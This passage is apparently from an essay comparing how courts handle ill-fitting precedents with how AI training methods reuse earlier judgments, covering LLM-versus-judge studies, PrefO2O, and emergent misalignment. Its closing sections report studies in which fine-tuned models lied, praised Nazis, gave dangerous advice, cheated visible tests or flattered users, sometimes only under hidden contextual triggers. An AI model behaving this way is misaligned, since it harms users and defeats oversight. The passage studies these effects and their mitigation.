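The cases were apparently not human decisions either. Jin and colleagues describe them as "curated or self-generated", and the prompt printed in their paper has only a placeholder where the cases go. The models wrote their own reasoning, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in the tests. People had labeled the dataset that supplied the harmful requests, but their labels concerned safety in general and didn't serve as precedents. Every training request was one the model should refuse, so no case could have changed the correct answer. CADA therefore provides evidence about whether examples help a model apply a standard its developers have already chosen, but little evidence about whether a person's decision in one case can settle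 another.

### Language models and judges

Researchers have also compared models with people whose job is to follow precedent. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had used in an experiment with 31 U.S. federal judges. The appeal came from a real war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or didn't.

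GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students who had done the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. According to a summary of the work, Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule made no difference, and neither did telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

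The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment. Human judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

A larger comparison confirms the rigidity but complicates the finding about precedent. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 50,000 decisions on short invented disputes from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Seeing precedents affected people's decisions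 but had little effect on the models'.

This seems to contradict Posner and Saran, who found that precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o. The most likely explanation is that precedents influence a model mainly when nothing else settles the case. If a clear rule already decides a dispute, an earlier decision has little effect on a model that applies rules strictly. In the refund experiments, the policy left room for discretion, and past decisions had a large effect.

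A model that follows a court's rules may still weigh the facts differently. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares ten models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 decisions about the right to a fair trial. It estimates how much each of 45 yes-or-no facts, on matters such as delay and access to a lawyer, counted for the court and for each model. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two sets of weights agree, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The results ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini, and the models that weighed facts more like the court also tended to predict its decisions better. However, GPT-5.4-mini had also identified the 45 facts in the decisions, which may have raised its score. The facts also give an incomplete picture of the court's reasoning. Given one case with a violation and one without, someone using these facts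 would correctly pick out the violation about 71 percent of the time.

### Is it good to follow precedent closely?

Posner and Saran don't regard GPT-4o's consistency as a clear advantage. They argue that experienced judges depart from strict rules because doing so is part of judging well, and that a model that decides like a law student lacks this skill.

The war crimes experiment is weak evidence for that view. A defendant's good character might justify a shorter sentence, but not a different reading of the law on war crimes. Under Lamond's test, a court could not distinguish a precedent on that basis, so GPT-4o did what the law requires of a judge. The judges may have been wiser than the law, or just swayed by a likable defendant. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it has no independent standard for the right result.

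The experiment also doesn't show how GPT-4o would respond to a legally relevant difference. A model could ignore sympathy because it considers each difference and rejects the irrelevant ones, or because it follows precedent whatever the facts. GPT-4o's explanation that sympathy was legally irrelevant suggests the first, but Posner warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. To find out, researchers would need to test a third version of the appeal, with a new fact that lawyers agree justifies a different result. They would also need to test newer models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

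In Case Law Grounding, closer adherence to past cases led to more accurate decisions for most groups. But accuracy was measured against the same group's past decisions or ratings. If a community's moderators regularly removed comments they should have kept, a procedure that copied their mistakes would score well.

### Cases that look alike but should come out differently

The robotics researchers applied human decisions from one kind of task to another, but none of these experiments did. Chen and Zhang used r/Games decisions for r/Games comments, and Yao and colleagues always drew the past cases from the same policy as the new request.

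Even within a single task, the experiments provide little evidence about cases that closely resemble each other but deserve different outcomes. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of 13 models on Korean court work, includes identifying relevant precedents as one of its four tasks, and many models struggled with it. But the wrong answers in that task are unrelated cases, so a model could reject them without noticing a subtle legal difference.

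Case Law Grounding is especially vulnerable to such cases because it retrieves past comments by similarity. Suppose a forum removes comments that use a slur, and someone quotes the slur to object to it. The closest past comments will probably be ones that used it as an insult. The selection step should exclude them, but if most of them get through, the vote will remove the objection too. Chen and Zhang don't report accuracy separately for such comments.

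The refund experiments come closer. Without past cases, Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries, so these were apparently not close calls for it. Yet changing the recorded decisions on near-copies changed its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points. Yao and colleagues found that past cases had only small effects on DeepSeek's decisions when requests weren't close calls, but those past cases were not near-copies of the requests.

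The remaining test is to give a model a request with a clear answer, along with near-copies that people rightly decided the other way. The refund materials contain suitable pairs. In one version of the game request, the player has played for 40 minutes, which guarantees a refund, and in another the player was banned for cheating, which rules one out. A researcher could show a model the second version with its correct denial, then count how often the model denies the first.

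## What do courts do with a precedent that fits badly?

A judge who finds a relevant difference between her case and a precedent can distinguish the precedent. Sometimes there is little or no difference, but she still thinks following the precedent would produce a bad result. Courts then have several other options, which vary in how much of the old decision they preserve. Some are available only to certain courts.

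### Refusing to extend a decision

Any court may decline to apply a decision to facts outside its ratio (the legal rule on which the decision rests), because courts don't have to follow a precedent that is only analogous. This is the mildest response, since it leaves the old decision's authority unchanged.

The U.S. Supreme Court took this course in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in a string of robberies and obtained records from his wireless carriers that gave 12,898 locations for his phone over 127 days. They had court orders but no warrant, which would have required stronger evidence.

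The government relied on *United States v. Miller* (1976), which held that the Constitution did not protect a customer's privacy in his bank's records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which held the same about the phone numbers a person dials. In both cases, the Court reasoned that the person had voluntarily given the information to a company. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of the nine Justices, thought this reason barely applied to a phone that reports its location whenever it is on. He added that months of locations reveal far more about someone's life than a list of dialed numbers. The Court declined to extend the two decisions, but left them in force for bank records and dialed numbers.

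Justice Kennedy dissented. He saw no real difference between location records and other business records the government could already demand, so he thought *Miller* and *Smith* covered the case. If he was right, the majority narrowed those decisions, which is a more serious step than declining to extend them.

### Narrowing it

The American law professor Richard Re calls that step narrowing. In *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (2014), he distinguishes it from refusing to extend a precedent. A court refuses to extend a precedent when it doesn't apply the precedent to new facts that the best reading doesn't cover. A court narrows a precedent when the best reading does cover the new facts, but the court adopts a more limited reading and doesn't apply it.

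One of Re's examples is *Harris v. Quinn* (2014). A 1977 decision, *Abood*, had allowed government employers to charge workers who hadn't joined a union a fee toward the cost of bargaining for them. *Harris* concerned home-care assistants in Illinois. The state paid them, but their disabled clients hired and supervised them. The majority spent more than three pages criticizing *Abood* but didn't overrule it. Instead, the majority held that *Abood* didn't extend to workers who were only partly public employees. The four dissenters thought that *Abood* easily covered the assistants.

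Re considers narrowing legitimate if the court's reading is reasonable and fits the surrounding law. He doesn't require the court to be as sure that the precedent was wrong as it would need to be to overrule it. The court may even think the old case came out correctly and only its rule was too broad.

He limits this defense to courts that can overrule the decision in question, but lower courts narrow precedents too. In *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below* (2016), Re reports that they often adopt narrower readings of the Supreme Court's opinions than the most persuasive ones. He sees benefits in this, such as updating obsolete precedents and limiting the harm from the Court's errors. In a post on SCOTUSblog, he argues that an unclear precedent is a kind of delegation to lower courts, letting them make adjustments using their own knowledge. The drawback is that different courts will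 narrow the same decision in different ways, so the law will vary from place to place.

### Why a lower court may distinguish what it cannot overrule

A court with no power to overrule a decision can still distinguish it, which means making an exception based on a new fact. On the account that Lamond defends in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lower court that does this accepts the earlier weighing of reasons, so it doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. Overruling the decision would mean claiming that the higher court had weighed the original facts wrongly, and a court hierarchy can't work if lower courts may act on such claims.

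This power makes the law less predictable. A rule treats a whole class of cases alike despite their differences, so people can tell in advance where they stand. If every court can make exceptions, a lawyer whose client received trust property and spent money repairing it can tell him the ratio of the trust case, but can't promise him a result.

The loss of certainty is smaller than it might seem, because common-law lawyers regard a precedent as subject to unstated exceptions from the start, and a competent lawyer would warn a client about them. Someone who received trust property as a gift and kept it can still be fairly sure of losing the case. The uncertainty mainly affects people whose cases have something new in them.

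### Confining it to its facts

A court that has come to reject the principle behind one of its decisions may still apply that decision to cases with the same facts, while applying a new principle to all other cases. Rice and Boeglin (2019), in *Confining Cases to Their Facts*, call this "confining" and describe it as close to overruling.

In *Sea-Land Services v. Gaudet* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court let the widow of a longshoreman recover damages for the loss of his companionship after a fatal injury in territorial waters. In *Miles v. Apex Marine* (1990), the Court ruled out such damages in wrongful-death suits under general maritime law. But it kept *Gaudet* for longshoremen in territorial waters, so their widows could still recover these damages on a principle that the Court no longer accepted.

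A court can normally distinguish a precedent only if a factual difference justifies a different result, but once a decision has been confined to its facts, any difference from those facts is enough, whether or not it matters in principle.

Courts also often fail to specify those facts. In 1929 the Supreme Court refused damages to a railroad worker named Rock, who got his job by sending another man to take his medical examination. In 1961 the Court limited that decision to "its precise facts" without listing them. Justice Frankfurter remarked that this "does not mean that the plaintiff must be named Rock", but later courts struggled for years to work out what the limit meant. A judge who dislikes a confined decision can describe its facts so precisely that no new case will match them.

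A court can confine only its own precedents in this sense, because a lower court has no authority to reject a principle that a higher court has announced. Rice and Boeglin would allow a court to confine a decision only to protect people who arranged their affairs around it, and only if the confined decision still covers a substantial share of those people. In practice, courts have also confined decisions to avoid the formal requirements for overruling them. Three-judge panels on the federal appeals courts may not overrule their court's earlier decisions, but they have often left those decisions with little effect by confining them.

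### Setting it aside as an oversight

English courts can disregard a decision as *per incuriam* (roughly, "through lack of care") if the earlier court overlooked a statute or binding precedent that would have changed its decision. They can't do so merely because the earlier court considered the right law and reasoned badly.

A court may disregard its own earlier decision as per incuriam, meaning made in ignorance of relevant authority, but it may not disregard the decision of a higher court on that ground. England's Court of Appeal tried to in 1971. A retired naval officer, Captain Broome, had won damages from the publisher of a book about a wartime convoy, including £25,000 to punish the publisher. A 1964 House of Lords decision, *Rookes v. Barnard*, had restricted punitive damages. The Court of Appeal declared that the Lords had decided *Rookes* per incuriam by ignoring two of their own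 earlier decisions, and it told trial judges not to follow *Rookes*. In 1972, the Lords upheld the award but rebuked the Court of Appeal, which had no power to release judges from a House of Lords decision.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a formal model of precedent, defines a per incuriam decision more broadly, as one that goes against a binding precedent when the court had no authority to do so. This includes decisions by courts that knew of the precedent and openly disobeyed it. If a lower court purports to overrule a higher one, its decision is per incuriam and overrules nothing. A program that tracks which decisions are still in force therefore has to check a court's authority before it removes any precedent the court claims to have overruled.

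### Overruling it

Overruling is the most drastic response, so courts restrict it. The House of Lords regarded its own decisions as binding until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them when that seemed right. The Court of Appeal is ordinarily bound by its own decisions. In the United States, a federal appeals court can generally overrule its own decisions only when its full bench sits. A court usually needs more than a belief that the earlier decision was wrong; the U.S. Supreme Court, for example, asks for a "special justification".

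English law on rape in marriage shows how a doctrine can weaken for decades before a court abandons it. The exemption for husbands came from the judge Sir Matthew Hale, who wrote in a treatise published in 1736 that a wife consented to intercourse by marrying and could not take her consent back. Nobody tried to extend the exemption to unmarried couples, and judges began to make exceptions to it. In 1949 one held that it ended when magistrates had ordered the couple to live apart. In 1954 another held that a wife's petition for divorce did not end it, but in 1974 a court held that a provisional divorce decree did.

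These exceptions undermined the reason for the rule. If a wife could withdraw her consent with the help of a court order, it was hard to see why she couldn't withdraw it by saying so. In *R v R* (1991), the wife had left her husband and told him she meant to seek a divorce, but she had no court order. He broke into her parents' house and tried to rape her. The House of Lords held unanimously that the exemption was no longer part of English law, rather than adding another exception for couples who had separated informally.

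The Lords rejected a doctrine that rested on a treatise and later cases, rather than overruling a single decision, but the effect on the husband was the same. A court that overrules a decision normally treats the new law as having always applied, so the Lords upheld his conviction for something he had done two years before they ruled. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in 1995 that the ruling had been foreseeable, partly because English courts had been moving in that direction for years.

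### When two precedents conflict

Courts don't always overrule an old decision when they change direction, so a later judge may find two precedents that conflict. If the precedents come from courts of different rank, a lower court must follow the higher court's decision. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) presents a formal model for resolving such conflicts that includes both the hierarchy of courts and the dates of cases. Rank can't settle a conflict between two decisions of the same court. In *Young v. Bristol Aeroplane* (1944), England's Court of Appeal held that it could choose between two conflicting decisions of its own.

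Ilaria Canavotto, who proposed building machine norms from case decisions, has worked out what such a record still requires. Horty's reason model, in its original form, allows a new decision only if the whole collection of cases stays free of contradictions. Once the collection contains one contradiction, no new decision can meet that condition. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a suggestion of Horty's that a court should simply add no new contradictions:

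$$\mathrm{inc}(\Gamma \cup \{c\}) \subseteq \mathrm{inc}(\Gamma)$$

Here Γ is the collection of past cases, c is the new decision together with its reason, and inc lists the contradictions, which are pairs of reasons that the cases rank both ways.

Her example concerns people who move abroad and ask to pay their income tax there. Their home country objects.

| | Facts for the home country | Facts for the person who moved | Winner | Stated reason |
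|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Home country | Only one month abroad |
| Mrs. B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Mrs. B | Permanent job |
| Mr. C | Only one month abroad, house at home | Permanent job abroad | To be decided | |

In Mr. A's case, the court ranked the short stay above the job, and in Mrs. B's case it did the reverse. To rule for Mr. C, the court would have to rank his job above the short stay and the house together. Mr. A's case implies the opposite, and Mrs. B's case doesn't support that ranking because she had no house at home. Ruling for Mr. C would therefore create a new contradiction, while ruling for his home country would not, so the court must rule against him.

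Canavotto proves that a court always has at least one permitted decision, however much past cases contradict each other. The rule is also practical to apply. Checking it directly with ten factors on each side would mean examining more than a million pairs of opposing reasons. Her shortcut instead compares the proposed decision with the past cases, and it needs at most 300 comparisons when there are 100 cases on each side.

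The contradiction in her example comes from the reason given for ruling for Mrs. B, not from the result. Mrs. B had a bank account abroad and Mr. A didn't, so a court could have ruled for her because of the job and the account together without contradicting his case. A reason that lists too few facts can therefore create a conflict between compatible decisions.

*An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) adds a way to explain such results. It considers Mr. C's facts a few at a time. The short stay alone favors his home country. Adding the job lets him cite Mrs. B's case in response, but adding the house defeats that response. The explanation therefore identifies the house as the main reason he loses.

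Sometimes both outcomes are permitted even though each contradicts some precedent. Canavotto suggests preferring the outcome that fewer past cases oppose, provided at least as many support it as support the other. This is a reasonable tiebreaker when the precedents have equal authority, but a plain count gives a trial court's ruling the same weight as one from the highest court. It would be sensible to consider the courts' rank too, as Di Florio and colleagues do.

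### Overruling in disguise

Barry Friedman, an American constitutional scholar, calls much of the Supreme Court's narrowing "stealth overruling". As Re reports his argument, the Justices draw distinctions that they know don't work, because overruling a precedent openly would attract attention. The public then can't see how constitutional law is changing, and lower courts must apply incoherent rules.

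Rice and Boeglin describe a similar case involving suits against federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let people sue federal officers for damages over unconstitutional searches, and by 1980 it had allowed two other kinds of constitutional claim. In 2017 it kept all three decisions but held that even "a modest extension" of them counted as a new context. In a new context, judges should hesitate to allow a suit if Congress might be better placed to decide. The Court never said it was confining the decisions to their facts, but Rice and Boeglin think it may have done so in effect.

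Re replies that narrowing isn't especially stealthy. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Court arguably narrowed a precedent on pay discrimination. Justice Ginsburg read her dissent aloud, newspapers reported it, and Congress changed the law in 2009. That same year, the Court openly overruled a precedent on police questioning, and hardly anyone noticed.

He also argues that gradual change lets a court learn. If the Justices suspect that a precedent is wrong, they can limit the damage now and see what later cases, legislators and scholars reveal. They can restore the precedent if their doubts prove mistaken, whereas a court that has overruled a decision can revive it only by overruling again. Friedman doubts that the Court gathers such information and thinks the Justices are more likely testing public opinion.

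The later history of *Abood* offers some support to each side. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), four years after *Harris*, the Supreme Court overruled *Abood*. The majority argued that unions could not claim to have relied on it, because they had been "on notice for years" of the Court's misgivings. The earlier criticism did give people warning, as the exceptions to the marital exemption had in England. But the Court had also produced some of the evidence it then used to justify overruling. Gradual change is better evidence of learning when the new cases reveal something about the rule, as they did in England, where each exception made the idea of permanent consent harder to defend.

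### What keeps these powers in check

Courts generally have to publish their reasons, so readers can test them. Because Roberts had to state why phone locations differ from bank records, Kennedy could argue that they don't. Re describes the published opinion as the main way in which unelected judges account for what they do. Courts that confine a decision escape much of this scrutiny. Rice and Boeglin found that courts rarely explain why they confine a decision instead of overruling it.

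Opposing parties raise objections that a judge might miss or prefer to avoid. In *R v R*, the husband's lawyers pointed out that Parliament had defined rape in 1976 as "unlawful" intercourse, which arguably preserved the marital exemption. The Lords had to answer this, and held that the word added nothing. A party who benefits from a precedent has good reason to attack a weak argument for distinguishing it. When a developer decides to drop some old preference labels, nobody has that role unless she assigns it. Even in court, the people whom the ruling will affect later usually have no lawyer present.

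Higher courts correct lower courts on appeal, as happened to the Court of Appeal in Captain Broome's case. Nobody can appeal from the highest court, so the checks on it are weaker. Dissenting judges can expose a bad distinction, and later judges can reverse it. Legislators can change the law if the decision interpreted a statute, as Congress did after *Ledbetter*. But when the U.S. Supreme Court narrows a constitutional right, an ordinary statute can't restore the Court's old reading of the Constitution.

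## What do AI methods do when earlier judgments fit badly?

A court that narrows or overrules a decision normally has to explain why, and other judges can challenge the explanation. Ordinary reward-model training has no such step, and it gives an old preference label the same influence whether or not it suits the new task. PrefO2O, the robot training method introduced earlier, is meant to improve on this by estimating how well each old judgment fits and giving less weight to those that fit badly.

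### Comparing preferences instead of movements

PEARL matches raw recordings of a robot arm's situations and actions. Wang and colleagues thought these recordings differ too much between tasks to be a reliable guide. But they expected people's reasons for preferring one attempt to another to recur, since people generally like an arm that approaches its object efficiently and handles it steadily. PrefO2O therefore matches the differences between attempts that led to those preferences.

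It uses three neural networks, trained together on the labels for the old tasks. The first turns each attempt into a short list of numbers, z. Subtracting attempt B's list from attempt A's gives Δz = z_A − z_B. The second network compresses Δz into a preference vector and then tries to reconstruct Δz from that vector. The third is a reward model that scores single attempts.

Suppose, to simplify, that z had two entries, for progress toward the object and for smoothness. Two attempts at a button come out as (5, 2) and (1, 2), and two attempts at a window as (14, 7) and (10, 7). The attempts look quite different, but both pairs have the difference (4, 0), meaning that the first attempt made more progress and was equally smooth. (The entries in the real method have no such names.)

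Training also has to keep comparisons from different tasks from settling in separate corners of the space, where nothing from one task would resemble anything from another. A penalty therefore pulls each task's preference vectors toward the same average and spread:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mom}} = \sum_{k} \left( \|\mu_k - \bar\mu\|^2 + \|\mathrm{std}_k - \overline{\mathrm{std}}\|^2 \right)$$

Here μ_k and std_k are the average and spread for task k, and a bar over either symbol marks the figure for all old tasks together. Another penalty keeps the preference vector predicting which attempt people chose. The first penalty carries some risk, because it makes tasks look alike on average even if people judge them by different standards.

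When the arm starts practicing the new task, Wang and colleagues freeze the second network so that the standard of comparison stays fixed, while the first and third keep learning. The method then matches pairs of new attempts with the old comparisons. Like PEARL, it uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, but it applies it to the preference vectors. For each new pair, the method adds up the strengths of the matches with old comparisons that carry each label (first better, second better or no preference) and assigns the label with the highest total.

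### How much a carried label counts

A new label's weight is its agreement multiplied by its familiarity, the two numbers described earlier. Agreement is the winning label's share of the vote. Familiarity is exp(−D/D̄), where D is the second network's error in reconstructing the new difference and D̄ is its average error on the old differences. Two invented examples, a good match and a poor match, illustrate the calculation.

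| | Good match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "first better" | 90% | 45% |
| Votes for "second better" | 10% | 35% |
| Votes for "no preference" | 0% | 20% |
| Reconstruction error, compared with average | Half | Double |
| Agreement | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Familiarity | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Combined weight | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Both comparisons get the label "first better". Training multiplies the penalty for a wrong prediction by the comparison's weight, so about nine poor matches count as much as one good one.

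PrefO2O also controls which comparisons it trains on. It sorts them into familiar and unfamiliar ones by their reconstruction error, and the unfamiliar share of each batch follows the schedule

$$\alpha(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a batch of 50, 10 comparisons are unfamiliar at the start, 30 halfway through and all 50 at the end. The definition of "unfamiliar" widens too. At first a new comparison counts as unfamiliar if its error exceeds that of 80 percent of the old ones, but by the end it only has to exceed the smallest. The idea is to learn from the more reliable labels first and then from a wider range of behavior.

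Neither the weights nor the schedule would detect a consistently backward match. Suppose the preference vectors in both the old and new tasks lie on a line, with "first better" at +1 and "second better" at −1. Pairing each +1 with a −1 preserves every distance as well as the correct pairing. Every label would then be wrong, even though the votes could be unanimous and the comparisons familiar. Wang and colleagues found that PrefO2O's labels were more accurate than those of the other methods they tested, so complete reversals can't have been common, but the matching formula doesn't rule them out.

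### What PrefO2O achieved

The Meta-World experiments normally used three old tasks with 100 human labels each. With those 300 labels and none for the new task, PrefO2O matched or beat a method that learned from scripted labels for the new task. It usually did better with several old tasks than with one, though some single tasks did almost as well.

The team also transferred labels between Meta-World and Robosuite, two simulators with different robots. PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points compared with transfer within one simulator, a much smaller drop than the adapted version of PEARL had.

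The researchers removed parts of PrefO2O one at a time to see which mattered. Performance fell most consistently when they removed the learned space and matched raw recordings instead. It fell less when they trained the three networks separately or dropped the second one. Without the reward model from the old tasks, the arm learned slowly at first but caught up on several tasks. The weighting and the schedule mattered mainly for stacking cubes and walking. Most of PrefO2O's success therefore came from better matching, and less came from how it handled bad matches.

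Finally, the team trained controllers in simulation and ran them on a real Kinova robot arm. PrefO2O stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10, respectively. The gap was large on both tasks, though ten trials per task is a small sample.

The learned space also suggests what the old labels carried over. The direction that separated preferred attempts from rejected ones was most strongly related to how much closer the arm got to the object, less to how straight its path was, and least to how smoothly it moved. In two examples, the method came fairly close to finding a shared reason for the preferences. It matched two attempts at sweeping an object with two at closing a window because the better attempt in each pair approached more efficiently. It matched another sweeping pair with a door-opening pair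 because both depended on whether the arm engaged the object.

But these reasons concern getting the job done, and the team measured success by whether the robot did it. The results don't show that the robot would respect a preference about how it does the job, such as not scratching the table. Preferences that depend on something absent from every old task are harder still, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the old comparisons involved anything breakable, nothing would have led the space to represent breakage, and an attempt that cracks a window may look like any other quick, direct attempt.

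### A low weight is not an exception

A court that distinguishes a precedent names the fact that makes the difference. If it lets a recipient of trust property keep the property because he borrowed against it, lawyers can criticize that reason, and the next person who borrowed can rely on it. A weight of 0.06 reduces one label's influence without identifying what was wrong with the match, so there is no stated reason to criticize or rely on. The same weight could result from disagreement among the old labels, a strange movement, or both.

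The weight also doesn't set a rule for later comparisons. When a similar comparison comes up, PrefO2O calculates a new weight, which may differ because the first network has since changed. Small weights can also add up, whereas a court that has rejected an analogy doesn't have to accept it because lawyers keep raising it. If 100 new comparisons resemble the poor match in the table and all get the wrong label, their combined weight is 6, the same as 11 good matches.

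Weighting does have an advantage over a court's choice between following a precedent and distinguishing it. A judge has to decide for one side even when the precedents barely favor it, while a training method can give a doubtful label a little weight. That is sensible when the errors are scattered, since they tend to cancel out. It helps much less when many labels are wrong for the same reason, which is when a court would make an exception.

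### Abstaining and asking for new labels

A developer could instead discard a label that fits badly. PrefO2O does something close to this only when "no preference" wins the vote, because its training penalty has no term for ties and so ignores the comparison. But that outcome reflects ties among the old labels, not a finding that they don't apply.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match all the weight in one set of comparisons with all the weight in the other, so every new comparison gets its full share of matches even if none of the old ones resembles it. Partial and unbalanced versions can leave some of the weight unmatched. In their survey of these methods, Zhu and colleagues list handling such mismatches in a principled way as an open problem.

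An invented example shows how abstaining could help. Suppose a method labels 100 new comparisons. It gives 60 labels high weights, and 90 percent of those are right. It gives the other 40 low weights, and 55 percent of those are right. Keeping all the labels gives 76 correct and 24 wrong. Discarding the 40 low-weight labels leaves 54 correct and 6 wrong, but the reward model then gets no direct training on the unfamiliar behavior. If people judge those 40 comparisons again without mistakes, 94 labels are correct. Relabeling takes 40 human judgments instead of 100, but it is worthwhile only if labels with low weights are wrong more often.

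New labels don't help every method equally. Wang and colleagues compared PrefO2O with PrefFew, an older method that learns from many tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one. They gave PrefFew the old labels that PrefO2O used, plus 100 human labels for the new task, and it still performed poorly. They think it had too few old labels, since PrefFew was designed for about ten thousand of them across ten tasks. They didn't test PrefO2O with a few new labels for its doubtful cases, which is probably the combination a developer would want.

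Asking only about doubtful cases would also miss the backward match described above, where every label has a high weight. A developer should therefore keep some of her budget for random checks of labels that look reliable. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, ten random checks will find at least one error about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), assuming that the people checking them judge correctly.

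### Transfer that nobody intended

In the cases so far, the developer meant to carry judgments to the new task, but training can also affect tasks she never considered. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its new training data was about code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

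These were examples to imitate rather than preference labels, but they raise the same question of how far a judgment on one task carries over to other tasks. Puri and Prakash later found a similar effect with labels. Reversing 1,000 medical preferences made a reward model favor harmful advice on other subjects.

How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, and 6 percent on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The rate on the eight questions rose from 20 to 65 percent when prompts resembled the coding tasks.

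Two control experiments help explain the result. In one, the model trained on secure answers to the same requests. In the other, it trained on the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The second control is more interesting here because the assistant's answers were identical and only the apparent reason for them, which a lawyer might call the ratio, had changed. Betley's team suggested that a teacher's request explains the insecure code without any malice on the assistant's part.

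Later work found some misalignment in that control. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions were framed as material for a class. In GPT-4o the figure was 0.3 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another team whose teaching control was significantly worse than the untrained model, and concludes that the control is "a graded quantity, not a floor". A good reason apparently limits the spread of misalignment but doesn't always stop it.

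### How general is the effect?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or mathematics made it broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code did. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four models it tested, and the two open ones were also above that size. So the risk seems greater in large models, which are the ones developers most want to use.

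Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became broadly misaligned. On average, the last copy that still behaved normally on other tasks had learned 93 percent of the coding task. A developer can therefore often limit the broader misalignment by stopping training early. Some may remain, since one large model stopped early still behaved like the fully trained one when they gave it adversarial prompts.

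Adding good examples can hide the problem too. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of standard questions, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. But when they told the same model to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same instruction, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code had a rate of 22.3 percent. In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered ordinary questions normally but gave misaligned replies 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

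These models had learned something like a distinction between contexts. Nobody had decided that fishing was a relevant difference, and a developer who didn't know about the poisoned recipes probably wouldn't think to test for it.

### Inoculation prompting

If the teaching requests worked because they explained the bad code, a developer might add an explanation to any training data she distrusts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this by training a model on examples with an added instruction that asked for the unwanted behavior, then leaving the instruction out when the model was in use.

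In the first experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would pick up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. This is probably because the instruction already made the model speak Spanish, so training did little to change its general habit of answering in English.

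The team then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, one contained answers that cheated on their tasks, and one only expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction sharply reduced misalignment in all three cases. With the insecure code, a placebo instruction that described a model writing code, without mentioning errors or malice, had no such effect. The models still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed, so it had kept the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects but had not eliminated the narrow behavior itself.

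Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to four kinds of flawed training data. In one, every coding answer passed the visible test by cheating, yet a model trained with either of the two best instructions solved more problems properly than it had before training. Instructions that brought out the bad behavior more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the model didn't follow instructions well enough for the test to work.

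The technique was also sensitive to wording. When the aim was to keep a model from flattering users about their math, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Inoculation also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave when asked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that instructions asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because the untrained model refused. An instruction to play a wicked advisor worked better.

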